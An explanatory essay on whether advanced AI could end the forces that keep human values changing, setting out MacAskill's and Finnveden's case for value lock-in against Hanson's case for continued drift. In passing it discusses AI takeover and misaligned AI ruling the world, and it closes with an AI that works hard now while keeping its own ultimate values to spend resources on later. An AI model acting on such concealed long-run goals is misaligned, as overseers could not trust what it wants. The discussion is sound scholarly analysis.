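# What kept human values changing, and whether advanced AI would end it

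## How a society's values change, and the question AI raises

A society's values are the things its people and institutions treat as good, right or worth pursuing, as their judgements and choices show. They cover matters as large as whether one person may own another and as small as how long a widow should wear black. In this minimal sense, an AI system that steadily favours some outcomes over others also has values, whether or not it feels anything about them.

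No human society has fixed its values permanently. A society's plasticity is the degree to which its guiding values can still change. The idea is central to the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which compares history to molten glass that people can still blow into many shapes but that may at some point cool and set. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, singles out the contentious claims behind this image: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from early plasticity to later rigidity.

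Chapter 4 of the book raises the worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might stop values from changing. AGI is AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The worry, roughly, is that values have kept changing because of a few ordinary features of human life, and that AGI could remove those features.

### What it would mean for the glass to set

Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. Lock-in is a stronger idea, and the term was used earlier in the study of technology. Goldstein (2022), in *Unlocking lock-in and path dependency*, found it well established in work on energy and transport but much less used outside infrastructure. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly beat better layouts because it came first and everyone had learned it. MacAskill doubts this example. He told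 the podcast run by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the case for the rival layout is weak, and that anyone who expected to type for a million years would take the time to switch anyway.

That reply works for keyboards because typists can see, by their own standards, that a layout is bad. It works less well for values because people's values are the standards they judge by, so a society with a cruel moral code may see nothing to fix.

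MacAskill considers the definition of lock-in in *AGI and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), the best available. In the full text, published by Forethought in 2023, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman worry most about global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt a value from outside it. Lock-in need not last until the end of civilisation, but the paper reserves the term for something that lasts at least millions of years and makes a large difference to how good the future is.

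The paper's probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations run their course but still cannot predict the weather or the exact DNA of people not yet born.

Finnveden and his co-authors define lock-in by how likely change is, rather than by whether anyone is able to make it. Most people take the term to mean that nobody can change something, and the philosopher Toby Ord defined it that way in *The Precipice* (2020), as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid "impossible" because it leaves unclear who is unable to make the change. Suppose a ruler staffs the government with AI systems built to dislike any amendment to the constitution. In one sense those systems could amend it, since they hold all the power, but they never will. A definition based on ability gives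 no clear answer about whether this is lock-in, while one based on probability counts it as lock-in. MacAskill makes the same point in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he argues that rulers who could change course but don't are among the central cases the concept should cover.

The probabilistic definition has some odd results. Human extinction counts as lock-in. So might a contest between the United States and China to become global hegemon, a power that no rival can resist, even if the winner's form of government went on changing for centuries, because the contest would have settled so much about the eventual outcome. The definition also draws no sharp line between lock-in and strong path dependence, since nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable". And, as *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges, it does not distinguish a society that has rashly frozen its first guess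 about how to live from one that has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to.

Also, the definition is about powerful actors, so everyone else's opinions could keep changing under a locked-in regime without affecting anything. But where ordinary people have some say, as voters, soldiers or parents, it makes sense to start with how a whole population's values change.

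### Three ways an average can move

On an imaginary island of 100 adults, 40 say a family may sell its land to outsiders and 60 say it may not. Some years later the island still has 100 adults, but 50 now say a family may sell. Quite different histories could explain that ten-point rise.

Perhaps people changed their minds. The same 100 adults are still there, and ten who used to say no now say yes. The average would be the same if 15 had switched to yes and five to no, because it shows only the net change. This is called intracohort change, where a cohort is the people born in the same span of years.

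Perhaps the number of islanders saying yes rose from 40 to 50 because they are different people. The 20 oldest islanders died, and only four of them had said yes. Twenty young people came of age, and 14 of them say yes. The total rose by ten even though nobody on the island has ever changed an opinion. This is cohort replacement. Its size is the share of the population that turned over (20 per cent) multiplied by the gap in support between the newcomers and the dead (70 per cent against 20 per cent, or 50 points), which gives ten points.

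Or perhaps one part of the island grew while another shrank. Say the islanders live in two villages of 50. By the harbour 30 people say yes, and inland only ten do. The harbour village prospers and grows to 75 people, while the inland village dwindles to 25. Opinion within each village is split as before, 60 per cent yes by the harbour and 20 per cent inland, but the island's total has risen from 40 to 50, with 45 people saying yes by the harbour and five inland. The sum has the same form as the last one. The harbour's share of the population rose by 25 points, and a quarter of the 40-point gap between the villages is ten points.

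These histories would look the same in a survey that gave only the island-wide figure, but the same shock would affect them very differently. If islanders stopped dying and having children, replacement would stop, and so would any growth from births, but people could still persuade one another. The products also show that turnover and growth don't change the average on their own. If the young think exactly as the old did, or if both villages hold the same opinions, the gap is zero and the average stays the same.

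### The four forces

People who argue about AI and values usually have four forces in mind. *Persistent Path-Dependence* mentions death, the inability of each generation to determine the values of the next, and disruption by outsiders. *What We Owe the Future* mentions immigration and competition between cultures, in passages that the economist Robin Hanson quotes at length in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022).

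**Death and generational turnover.** A society's average values can change as old people die and younger ones replace them. The faster the turnover, the more any gap between old and young shifts the society's average each year. Turnover matters most among rulers. A ruler's successor may want something else, which is why regimes that seek stability have a succession problem.

**Imperfect transmission.** Cultural transmission is the passing of values and practices from parents, peers, teachers and institutions to others, and its fidelity is how closely the learner ends up matching the source. Low fidelity also changes a society's average mainly through replacement, as older people give way to younger ones whose values differ from theirs. This can happen even if the errors favour neither side. Suppose one island child in ten grows up to hold the opposite view to their parents, whatever that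 view is. The 60 islanders who say no then raise six who say yes, the 40 who say yes raise four who say no, and the share saying yes rises from 40 to 42 per cent in a generation without anyone arguing for either view. Change that is not guided by selection is called cultural drift.

**Migration.** Like a new cohort, migrants change who belongs to the society that receives them. Newcomers and hosts may then change each other's minds through persuasion or imitation. Migration also enlarges the receiving society at the expense of the one that people leave, which MacAskill's book lists among the ways a culture gains power. The effect on the world as a whole is less direct, because the move itself doesn't change the global average of people's values. That average changes only if the migrants, their hosts or their children go on to live and think differently than they otherwise would have.

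**Competition among societies** changes values mainly when some societies grow at others' expense. A society may conquer its neighbours, have more children, or cope better in a new environment, and its values spread with it. The general term is cultural selection, the spread of some values over others because their holders survive, grow, win or attract imitators. Imitation belongs in the changed-minds column, because a society that copies a successful rival may lose no people or territory.

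The list omits internal rebellion and new technologies that favour some values over others, both of which *AGI and Lock-in* also discusses. The larger omission is argument. Someone can read a book and give up eating meat without any death, migration or defeat by a rival society. MacAskill's book gives reason, reflection and empathy the leading role in improving moral views, while Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far. The disagreement matters a good deal for AI because, if argument is a strong influence, values could go on changing after all four forces had stopped.

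### Three claims and three positions

The worry that one set of values could be locked in predates advanced AI. A forum post titled *C.S. Lewis on value lock-in* finds a version of it in Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which treats power over nature as a power that some people hold over others. The *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future cite Alan Turing's 1951 remark that there would be no question of machines dying, and an early discussion by the economist Bryan Caplan, in 2008, of how technology might make totalitarianism last. MacAskill's chapter connected these ideas to the four forces. An AGI could be copied exactly and need not age, and if one set of values came to dominate the world, no competitor would be left to displace it.

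This short version of the argument combines three claims that need separate support. The first is the historical claim that the four forces caused the recorded changes in values. The second is a forecast that AI will remove those forces. The third is a moral judgement that losing them would be bad.

Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. If most past change came from living people changing their minds, AI might abolish death and end all rivalry between states, as forecast, and values would still change much as before. Or if the forces really did drive history but the aims of software that never dies also drift, the historical claim would be true and the forecast would fail. AI might also make lasting stability possible without anyone choosing it. Finnveden and colleagues argue chiefly that very stable institutions would be feasible, and say much less about whether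 people would build them.

The moral judgement can be wrong even if the other two claims are true. MacAskill's main reason for it, as he told the podcaster Tim Ferriss, is that most present moral views are probably wrong, so locking them in would lock in their mistakes. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, reads the book as arguing that later generations will probably have better moral understanding than this one. But someone who thinks the old forces changed values more or less at random, without tending to improve them, has less reason to regret losing those forces. Some things may also be worth keeping permanently. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests basic human rights, and raises the possibility of institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

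There are three main positions on how AI would affect value change. The first, defended by Finnveden and his co-authors and by MacAskill, is that AGI would let those in power preserve their values for an extremely long time, because the things that used to interrupt them would no longer apply. Hanson argues instead that values would probably keep changing, since immortal organisations and immortal software already change their values and a single power is unlikely to take over the world. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third view, that AI models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added confidence and learn them again, so that existing views harden. The paper uses "lock-in" in its own sense, for a state in which one set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle. This mechanism needs neither AGI nor a hegemon, and it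 affects how living people change their minds, the one source of value change that the four forces mostly don't affect.

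## The case that advanced AI would let values be fixed

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman begin their case for lock-in, which MacAskill builds on, by explaining why nobody has yet managed to fix a society's values in place.

### Why rulers could not make their values last

Many rulers have tried to make their values permanent. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of the pharaoh Akhenaten, who suppressed worship of every Egyptian god except the sun disc Aten and put up monuments with names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, Egyptians gradually went back to the old gods and demolished many of the monuments.

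Rulers have sometimes succeeded in destroying other people's values, but making their own last is harder. MacAskill mentions Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229. By 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. England's Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass.

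Besides death and imperfect transmission, MacAskill names another limit on rulers, who couldn't set up institutions that would reliably represent their goals after they died. Institutions were unreliable because people staffed them. As Finnveden and colleagues note, a person who takes on a task for someone else nearly always has other desires, such as survival, status and sex. A ruler therefore can't be sure that a general who swears loyalty today won't lead a coup next year.

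Researchers disagree about how much death itself mattered. In extracts from a book chapter in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, Caplan notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao's. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps totalitarian states solve the problem of succession. The 80,000 Hours podcast reports his estimate of an 80 per cent chance that Stalin would still rule Russia today if he had made himself immortal.

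Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, disagrees. Finnveden and colleagues report that his analysis of dictators suggests the average one would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing, presumably because something else usually removes dictators first. The average matters less than the longest reign, since one ruler who lasted for thousands of years would be enough to fix values. Still, if Sandberg is right, a ruler who merely stopped ageing would gain little, and the argument depends much more on what AGI does to the people around the ruler.

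### Minds that last and staff that stay loyal

An AI model consists of weights, which are numbers that its owners can copy exactly and store in many places. It doesn't age, and if someone destroyed one copy, the others would survive. MacAskill adds that AGI might speed up medicine enough to end ageing in people as well.

MacAskill imagines that in the 1950s Stalin had uploaded his mind to a computer, or trained an AGI that closely imitated his personality. He could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, which would have removed both the need for a successor and the threat of a plot by his officers. MacAskill thinks such a regime could persist indefinitely unless outsiders interfered.

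Stalin may be a poor choice for this thought experiment. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly about oneself, so copies of a single brain could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. In a Politburo made up of copies of Stalin, each copy would presumably want to be in charge. Human values also drift in ways that a designer could avoid. For both reasons, Finnveden and colleagues put more weight on new kinds of AI mind, built to care about an institution's goals and little else.

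Advanced AI systems would make unusually good staff for a regime. The regime could test their behavior in thousands of simulated crises before giving them any real responsibility, and it might also be able to read their thoughts. If AI systems grew the food, ran the power stations and commanded the troops, the human population couldn't bring down the regime by refusing to work.

All this assumes that people can solve the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody has solved it, but they think a regime bent on lock-in would face an easier version. The regime would need only AI of roughly human ability, so it wouldn't have to control anything much cleverer than its own experts. If it already dominated the world, it could also ban rival AI systems, and so could use safe methods even if they were slow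 and expensive.

The AI also would not need to share its makers' values exactly. Suppose an AI shares 90 per cent of a founder's aims and never changes, while the founder's family loses 5 per cent of what remains in each generation. By the third generation, the family shares only about 86 per cent of the founder's aims, less than the AI does.

According to Finnveden and colleagues, if alignment proved too hard, misaligned AI systems would likely rule the world. So failing to solve alignment would probably not bring back the ordinary human world in which values keep changing.

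### Designed successors and edited preferences

MacAskill expects most of the beings that people create after AGI to be AI systems, whose preferences their makers will choose. With advanced enough technology, parents might also choose the preferences of their biological children. A dictator who could do this would have little need for secret police. In Margaret Atwood's novel *The Handmaid's Tale*, much of the population secretly hates the regime, but MacAskill thinks the subjects of a post-AGI dictatorship would more likely be designed to approve of it.

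The same technology could also fix values without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science progresses as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If so, it depends on new minds that nobody has pushed too hard towards current moral views. Once people can design minds, they may well push hard, because parents generally want their children to be good and will judge what is good by their own standards. This route to lock-in may be more plausible than dictatorship, since it doesn't require anyone to want power.

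Neither long life nor designed children would stop living people from changing their minds, so argument might keep values changing even after the four forces had stopped. MacAskill answers that people could fix their own values by modifying themselves. At present people can alter their preferences only clumsily, for example by finding new friends or taking up meditation. A digital person could have the relevant weights edited directly, and neuroscience might eventually allow something similar for biological brains.

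Someone with this power might use it to make sure no argument could change a belief they hold. MacAskill's examples are a religious zealot who chooses to be unshakeably certain, and a political extremist who proves their loyalty by choosing never to prefer another party. More ordinary people might do it under social pressure, for instance to show that they could never adopt views their community finds abhorrent. Some preferences would also give people a reason to keep them. A person who chose to want to obey a particular teacher, and to want to keep that desire, would have no motive to undo the change.

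Even people who didn't deliberately fix their values might end up with values that depended on an accident. Many people prefer one thing to a second and the second to a third, yet prefer the third to the first. *Better futures*, the Forethought series that contains MacAskill's essay, suggests in a footnote that how a person resolves such inconsistencies may depend heavily on their circumstances at the time. This matters for the long-run future only if the people who edit their own preferences also hold power for a very long time.

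### A constitution that enforces itself

MacAskill combines several of these technologies in one example. A global hegemon (perhaps a country, a company or an alliance) wants to keep a constitution in force forever. The constitution can be of any length and complexity.

The first step is to align an AGI so that it understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. Enforcement would then no longer depend on human judges or ministers, who might privately want something else.

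Next it gives the AGI the power to enforce the constitution. The AGI might run the country outright. Or the hegemon might build every military and police robot to obey the constitution, to accept the AGI's rulings in disputed cases, and to stop anyone from building robots that don't.

The hegemon also stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so that no fire, earthquake or act of sabotage can destroy them all.

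The remaining difficulty is goal drift. AI systems doing real work must keep learning, and what they learn could gradually change their goals. The hegemon therefore stores the original AGI and reloads it from time to time to check whether the working systems still have the goals they started with. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it.

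Suppose the constitution bans weapons of mass destruction, and after 300 years someone invents a device that might or might not count as one. A human court would have to interpret the old wording, and its ruling would depend partly on the values of the judges at the time. The hegemon could instead restart the original AGI, describe the device and ask whether the ban covers it. It could also, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, run many copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and check whether their answers match.

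This procedure would work as well for a cruel constitution as for a kind one. Finnveden and colleagues think an AGI could preserve goals such as democratic decision-making, reverence for a particular religion, and doing whatever a particular group of people would have wanted. The last of these fixes only whose judgement counts and leaves the content open.

The scheme could work without a dominant world power. According to MacAskill, a single country could adopt it at home, and its values would last if it later dominated the world or could reliably keep a share of power. Two rival countries could also make a permanently binding treaty if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AI would uphold it.

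Two rival powers might both want a treaty enforced by AI. Wars sometimes happen because neither side can trust the other to keep its promises. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the two sides could jointly design an AI to represent a compromise between them and give it the means to enforce that compromise. Lock-in is then harder to dismiss as something only a dictator would want, because people could bring it about while trying to prevent a war.

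### When there is nothing left to invent

New technology has often changed which values do well. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of agriculture, which led larger groups to live close together and favoured more hierarchical forms of government. It probably also made people more accepting of hierarchy. Printing later helped Protestantism spread. Even if a regime had solved the problems of death and disloyalty, a new invention could still make its values a handicap.

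If there are only so many important things to invent, new technology can't keep upsetting the existing order forever. The disruption would stop at technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has discovered all the major technologies. MacAskill expects it to lessen well before then, as new discoveries become rarer. Advanced AI would also help rulers foresee droughts, epidemics and the results of their own mistakes.

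Technology might stop favouring particular values even earlier. Early farming favoured hierarchy because some ways of organising people got more out of the land than others. But suppose every group could build AI workers and soldiers that were equally capable whatever their ultimate goals. An egalitarian group and a hierarchical one would then have equally good harvests and armies, and neither would have to change its values to keep up.

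Finnveden and colleagues think that if this held, and if people also stopped dying, could easily align AI with any goal and had reached technological maturity, the world's values might stabilise without anyone making a special effort. They call this combination of conditions "not very unlikely".

The obvious objection is that human societies have always changed. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, yet still ends up in a single slot. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats past change as proof of future change, but it doesn't show that societies are changing any less. Nobody knows how many inventions are possible. If AGI sets off an explosion of new technology, as MacAskill thinks more likely than not, life should become more turbulent for a while before it becomes calmer, and a regime would have to survive that turbulence first.

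### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could extend its hold on power in stages, without a plan at the start for keeping it forever. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make it very likely that they stay in power for ten years. They use those ten years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could start to live indefinitely before anyone had a cure for old age, as long as medicine added more than a year to their life expectancy every year.

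Whether the analogy works depends on how fast the danger falls. Suppose the regime has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in its first ten years, another 10 per cent chance in the next 20, another in the next 40, and so on. The average yearly risk halves with each period, but the regime would eventually lose power because it faces an endless series of one-in-ten risks. Even so, after 20 of these periods, or about ten million years, it would have a 12 per cent chance of still being in power.

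To have a chance of lasting forever, the regime must also keep reducing its risk of falling in each period. If that risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every period, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

A footnote in Forethought's *Better futures* gives the general rule for whether a regime could last forever. If h(t) is the rate at which the regime risks falling at time t, its chance of surviving until then is e raised to the power of minus the integral of h, which is the total risk so far. The regime has some chance of lasting forever only if that total stays finite, which requires the risk to shrink faster than 1/t. So a regime that becomes safer each year may still be certain to fall eventually.

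The regime can also fix more over time. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes how a group might at first secure only its own position and later begin to fix particular laws or values, without a grand plan. The point of no return could therefore come well before the technology for permanent lock-in exists, and MacAskill thinks it may already be within reach. He considers it possible that the American founders will turn out to have passed it. They wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted, in modified form, for over two centuries. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on those ideas, the founders will have steered the very long-run future.

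MacAskill sees a hopeful version of the same process, in which a short pause for reflection persuades leaders that they need a longer one. Jacob Watts, a commenter on the post, objected that the two cases differ. The story about a government assumes that its motives stay constant while its power grows, whereas people who stop to reflect may change theirs. The objection also shows that escape velocity requires leaders who secure another 40 years to still want the same things when those years are up, so the process would work much better with minds that don't change.

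### How confident the authors are

Most of this case is about what people could do, and Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change.

They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate completely. If it gave up growth and new technology, it would meet few situations that its original values didn't already cover. They also think the arguments about storing information and resisting disruption are solid. They are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful to a goal, since they know of no strong objection but can't rule out every source of drift.

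Stability for a trillion years is harder. The civilisation would have to leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable, and unforeseen physical events might disrupt it. Setting aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for that long, though they are not forecasting that such a society will exist. More cautiously, they say that its feasibility deserves a probability of at least 20 per cent.

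One argument Finnveden and colleagues give for expecting some lock-in is that even a small yearly chance of it accumulates. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the world enters a stable state, which it then never leaves. After 10,000 years, the chance that it has stayed out of all such states is only about one in 22,000. The weak point is the assumption that the yearly chance never falls towards zero. Finnveden and colleagues answer that if stable states became permanently very unlikely, someone or something must already have stabilised the world to some extent. Even if that's right, the argument shows only that some feature of society will settle, and that feature might not be its values.

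Advanced AI could also make people more willing to stabilize society. A very rich society could spend a lot on stability without anyone feeling poorer. And if AGI thinks far faster than people do, wars and changes of power might come so quickly that human leaders would have to make society much more stable just to live out their natural lives. Once they had done that, making it even more stable might take little extra effort.

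In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the 2025 essay, MacAskill estimates an over one in three chance that an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement) will start within ten years. He also estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century.

Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. MacAskill's estimate that it will fall by about a third by 2100 is roughly what one would get if three equally important coin tosses decided how good the future is, and one of them took place before then. He attributes most of the fall to events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He based the figure on his own judgement rather than a model, and it leaves most of the uncertainty in place. But a third is a lot for one century to settle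 if civilisation might last for millions of years.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* is more doubtful about lock-in by a totalitarian regime. A regime that tried to make itself permanent would face serious technical problems and resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world, and 80,000 Hours doesn't think it particularly likely to succeed. This is compatible with MacAskill's estimate, which also covers treaties, designed children and the first claims to other star systems.

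### Aliens and moral agreement

Finnveden and colleagues consider alien civilisations the most likely thing to upset an otherwise stable society. A regime could prevent any rival from arising on Earth and still meet one in space that was already stronger. The outcome would depend on whether attack or defence is easier across interstellar distances. They expect any such meeting to be billions of years away. Hanson, who raises the same problem in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, puts it at roughly a billion. A set of values could therefore last a thousand times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed before an alien civilisation displaced it.

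The other exception is moral reflection. There may be moral truths that any civilisation would find if it thought hard enough, whatever values it started with. Values would still settle, but they would end up the same no matter who had been in power. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their claim that AGI could stabilise many different sets of values would then be false for any institution that pursued philosophy seriously.

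Elsewhere in *Better futures*, MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse say they think such broad agreement is unlikely. If there are no moral truths, the values humans share are probably too vague to lead everyone to the same conclusion. If there are moral truths, people might discover them but not care enough to act on them.

Finnveden and colleagues note that values that would not survive examination can last as long as nobody examines them, and that a sufficiently powerful institution could stop people everywhere from doing philosophy. They hope few institutions would choose to do this.

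## The case that values would keep changing

Robin Hanson agrees with most of *What We Owe the Future*, but he thinks its idea of value lock-in mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and prevents anyone from departing from them. In the other, many groups compete in a world whose conditions have stabilized, without any of them taking over, and the values that most help their holders gradually become the most common. In his review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues mainly against the takeover scenario.

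### Things that outlive people and still change

Hanson thinks immortality is far from enough for either stable values or a takeover. Biologists until recently thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete constantly without any of them taking over. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change greatly. People also change their values during their lifetimes. Software never ages, yet Hanson says it "consistently rots".

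Firms are one of the weaker examples because they consist of people who leave and die. Finnveden and colleagues would expect an old firm to change, since they attribute the unreliability of institutions to their human staff, whom AI could replace. One reader of the review also objected that firms aren't really immortal, since founders leave, trade secrets leak and success makes companies complacent.

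When software rots, its file usually stays the same while the operating system and other programs change until the software no longer works with them. So a regime could keep a perfect copy of an AI's original values and still find the AI useless in a world it wasn't built for. The regime would then have to either update the AI and risk changing its values, or fall behind.

People who change their minds at 50 are better evidence for Hanson, because nobody has replaced them. But human brains didn't evolve to keep goals fixed, and an AI could perhaps be designed to. Hanson uses the term "value modularity" for the idea that an AGI would keep its values in a separate part of its mind while the rest went on learning. He sees many good reasons to doubt that AGI will work that way. Even if it did, freezing its values might not be enough. An AI that must protect "persons" could change its behaviour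 a great deal as it learned more about which things are persons.

Hanson thinks MacAskill's book offers only one scenario that could produce the takeover, in which a single AI improves itself so fast that it soon outclasses all of humanity. This scenario, known in the field as "foom", is associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Hanson has argued against it for years. MacAskill says in the book that slower scenarios with many AI systems are dangerous too, but Hanson complains that he never shows how they would lead to permanent rule. MacAskill's 2025 essay partly answers this complaint, since treaties enforced by AI and children with chosen preferences don't require foom.

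### Convergence without a winner

Competition could also make values settle, but it would take longer and nobody would choose the result. Suppose the people who hold one set of values own 1 per cent of the world economy, and their wealth grows 1 per cent a year faster than everyone else's. After about 460 years they would own half of it, and after another 460 years they would own 99 per cent. If they started with a tenth as much, they would reach each of those shares about 230 years later.

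The future depends on who wins if there is a takeover, but on which values are fittest under this simple kind of competition. In real competition, what succeeds depends partly on what everyone else is doing, and there may be several stable outcomes, much as some countries drive on the left and others on the right. The fittest values also keep changing as long as conditions do. Hanson guesses that centrally regulating competition would make values converge much sooner than competition alone would.

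In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge says that people's values also came from competition, and he thinks it is a mistake to treat them as an arbitrary set of preferences with no known origin. If competition continues among AI systems, it may favour values that people wouldn't like. *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, from a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025, is about this problem, particularly whether good values have built-in disadvantages when competing with others.

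### Fast change under weak selection

Since his review, Hanson has developed a theory of why modern values change so quickly. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that a culture stays suited to its circumstances only if there is enough variety among cultures and enough pressure on the ones that go wrong. More of both is needed, he argues, when the world changes faster or cultures change more on their own. He compares this to driving. A car stays on the road if the driver can see well and steer quickly, but not if it goes too fast on a winding road in fog.

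By Hanson's account, all this looked fairly good in 1700. Most people lived in peasant communities of about a thousand, of which there were hundreds of thousands. They lived close to starvation, so a community that adopted a harmful marriage custom might well shrink and lose its land to its neighbours. The world's population doubled only about once every thousand years, which left plenty of time to adapt, and people mostly tried to live as their parents had.

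Then national governments merged the peasant communities into one or two hundred national cultures, often by force, and in the last century the world's elites came to share something close to a single culture. The world economy now doubles in less than 20 years. Wars, famines and plagues rarely destroy a culture any more, and widely admired people are often reformers who set out to change one. Hanson concludes that present-day values change fast, with little to correct them when they go wrong. His blog lists a September 2026 post titled "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift" (Hanson, 2026).

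The theory doesn't apply equally to everything people do. Technology and business methods still evolve well, because a firm can try something new without asking anyone else. Moral and legal norms are harder to test, since people want everyone to follow the same ones. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview with Ivan, Hanson gives the example of organ donation, where he says Iran alone allows a practice that the rest of the world forbids. Other countries might copy Iran if it did spectacularly well, but otherwise they learn little from the experiment.

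Drift in this sense can follow a pattern. Hanson suspects that rich societies are returning to something like foragers' habits, with more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and less religion, self-control and war. Farming communities suppressed those habits because they needed to, and that need has weakened. People can also have good reasons for a change that selection didn't guide. Someone persuaded by an argument to support equality for women is still part of cultural drift if the argument has nothing to do with which societies survive. MacAskill might consider some of what Hanson calls drift to be moral progress.

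The theory's numbers are rough. When Ivan asked for a measure of cultural variety, Hanson admitted it is hard to know how much to weigh each difference between cultures. But he said that even ten deeply different cultures would be far fewer than hundreds of thousands, which seems right.

Hanson is too confident about what comes next. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and decline, after which small religious groups with many children take over. The Amish, whose numbers he puts at 400,000, have been doubling about every 20 years. At that rate they would need nearly 300 years to reach the world's present population. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that a lot can happen in 50 or 100 years, and that the Amish might become liberal as they grew. Hanson himself thinks that such groups, once they dominated the world, would eventually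 become rich, merge into a single culture and start to drift too, in which case values would never settle but may change in cycles.

Hanson also says youth movements have been a main channel of cultural change since about 1900, when secondary schools began to bring large numbers of teenagers together. In his surveys, the young end up winning at least three-quarters of their cultural conflicts with the old. If drift mostly works this way, a world of immortals with no new young people would have much less of it.

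### What Hanson expects of AI

In a dialogue in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a speaker called Robin says that values have changed throughout history and that we should expect them to keep changing even without AI. He asks whether people who fear AI are worried that the change will be faster or of a different kind.

Hanson's own writing suggests that AI's values could drift much as people's do. He told Ivan that people are making AI in their own image, so it will probably get its values and norms from culture, as people do. AI would differ from people mainly in how easily it multiplies. Companies could keep making copies until an AI's wages barely covered the cost of running it, and then a copy that earned slightly too little would not last long, which would bring back strong selection. But the AI systems might all share one culture, they would have to adapt to even faster change than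 people do now, and they might inherit the human taste for cultural reform. In that case, AI would fix only weak selection, one of the four things that Hanson thinks have gone wrong.

Hanson is more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, because people who wouldn't let markets run more of human life seem willing to let them run much of the AI world. Competition for profit might then push AI cultures towards whatever works. He thinks people could prevent this by loving AI too much and giving it rights that protect it from the market, or by fearing it too much and requiring it to follow human culture closely, which would stop it from evolving a culture of its own. In *The End of Culture* he repeats both warnings but says that drift might be fixed soon after AI replaces people throughout the economy.

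"Fixed" here means that selection would guide changes in values, which could still be large. A reader of *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* asked why anyone would want AI cultures to become more adaptive when the obvious adaptation would be to exclude people entirely. Nothing in Hanson's theory would prevent that.

His other scenario, in which AI has to follow human culture, doesn't produce lock-in either. If people's values keep drifting and their AI systems keep following them, the systems' values drift too. An AI can hold values fixed only if its makers align it with what they want now and don't require it to follow them when they change their minds.

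### Groups that never rot

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI's economic effects, made a related objection in April 2024 in the comments on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Leong, 2024), a forum post that shared a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. Barnett thought that civilisation has never had much central control over its values, so it wouldn't be surprising if that continued. He thought cultural and evolutionary forces could change values considerably even if people align AI successfully.

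Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, cited *AGI and Lock-in* and replied that the main counterargument is that groups in power can now be immortal and use digital minds. Barnett doubted that any group would last for a very long time without changing, dying or decaying, while keeping the same amount of power. He conceded that AGI could make some forms of lock-in more likely, but he considered a strong form soon after human labour becomes obsolete unlikely, though plausible.

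Barnett said little about what would make an immortal group decay. Competition is one possible cause, and it applies even to AI systems that would like to keep their values.

Some values help their holders outcompete others. Groups that love work, for example, will tend to outgrow groups that love leisure. But a clever enough AI that values leisure can see that enjoying itself now would put it at a disadvantage, so it works as hard as its rivals, gathers resources, and spends them later on what it cares about. Competition then affects what AI systems do for a while without affecting what they ultimately want.

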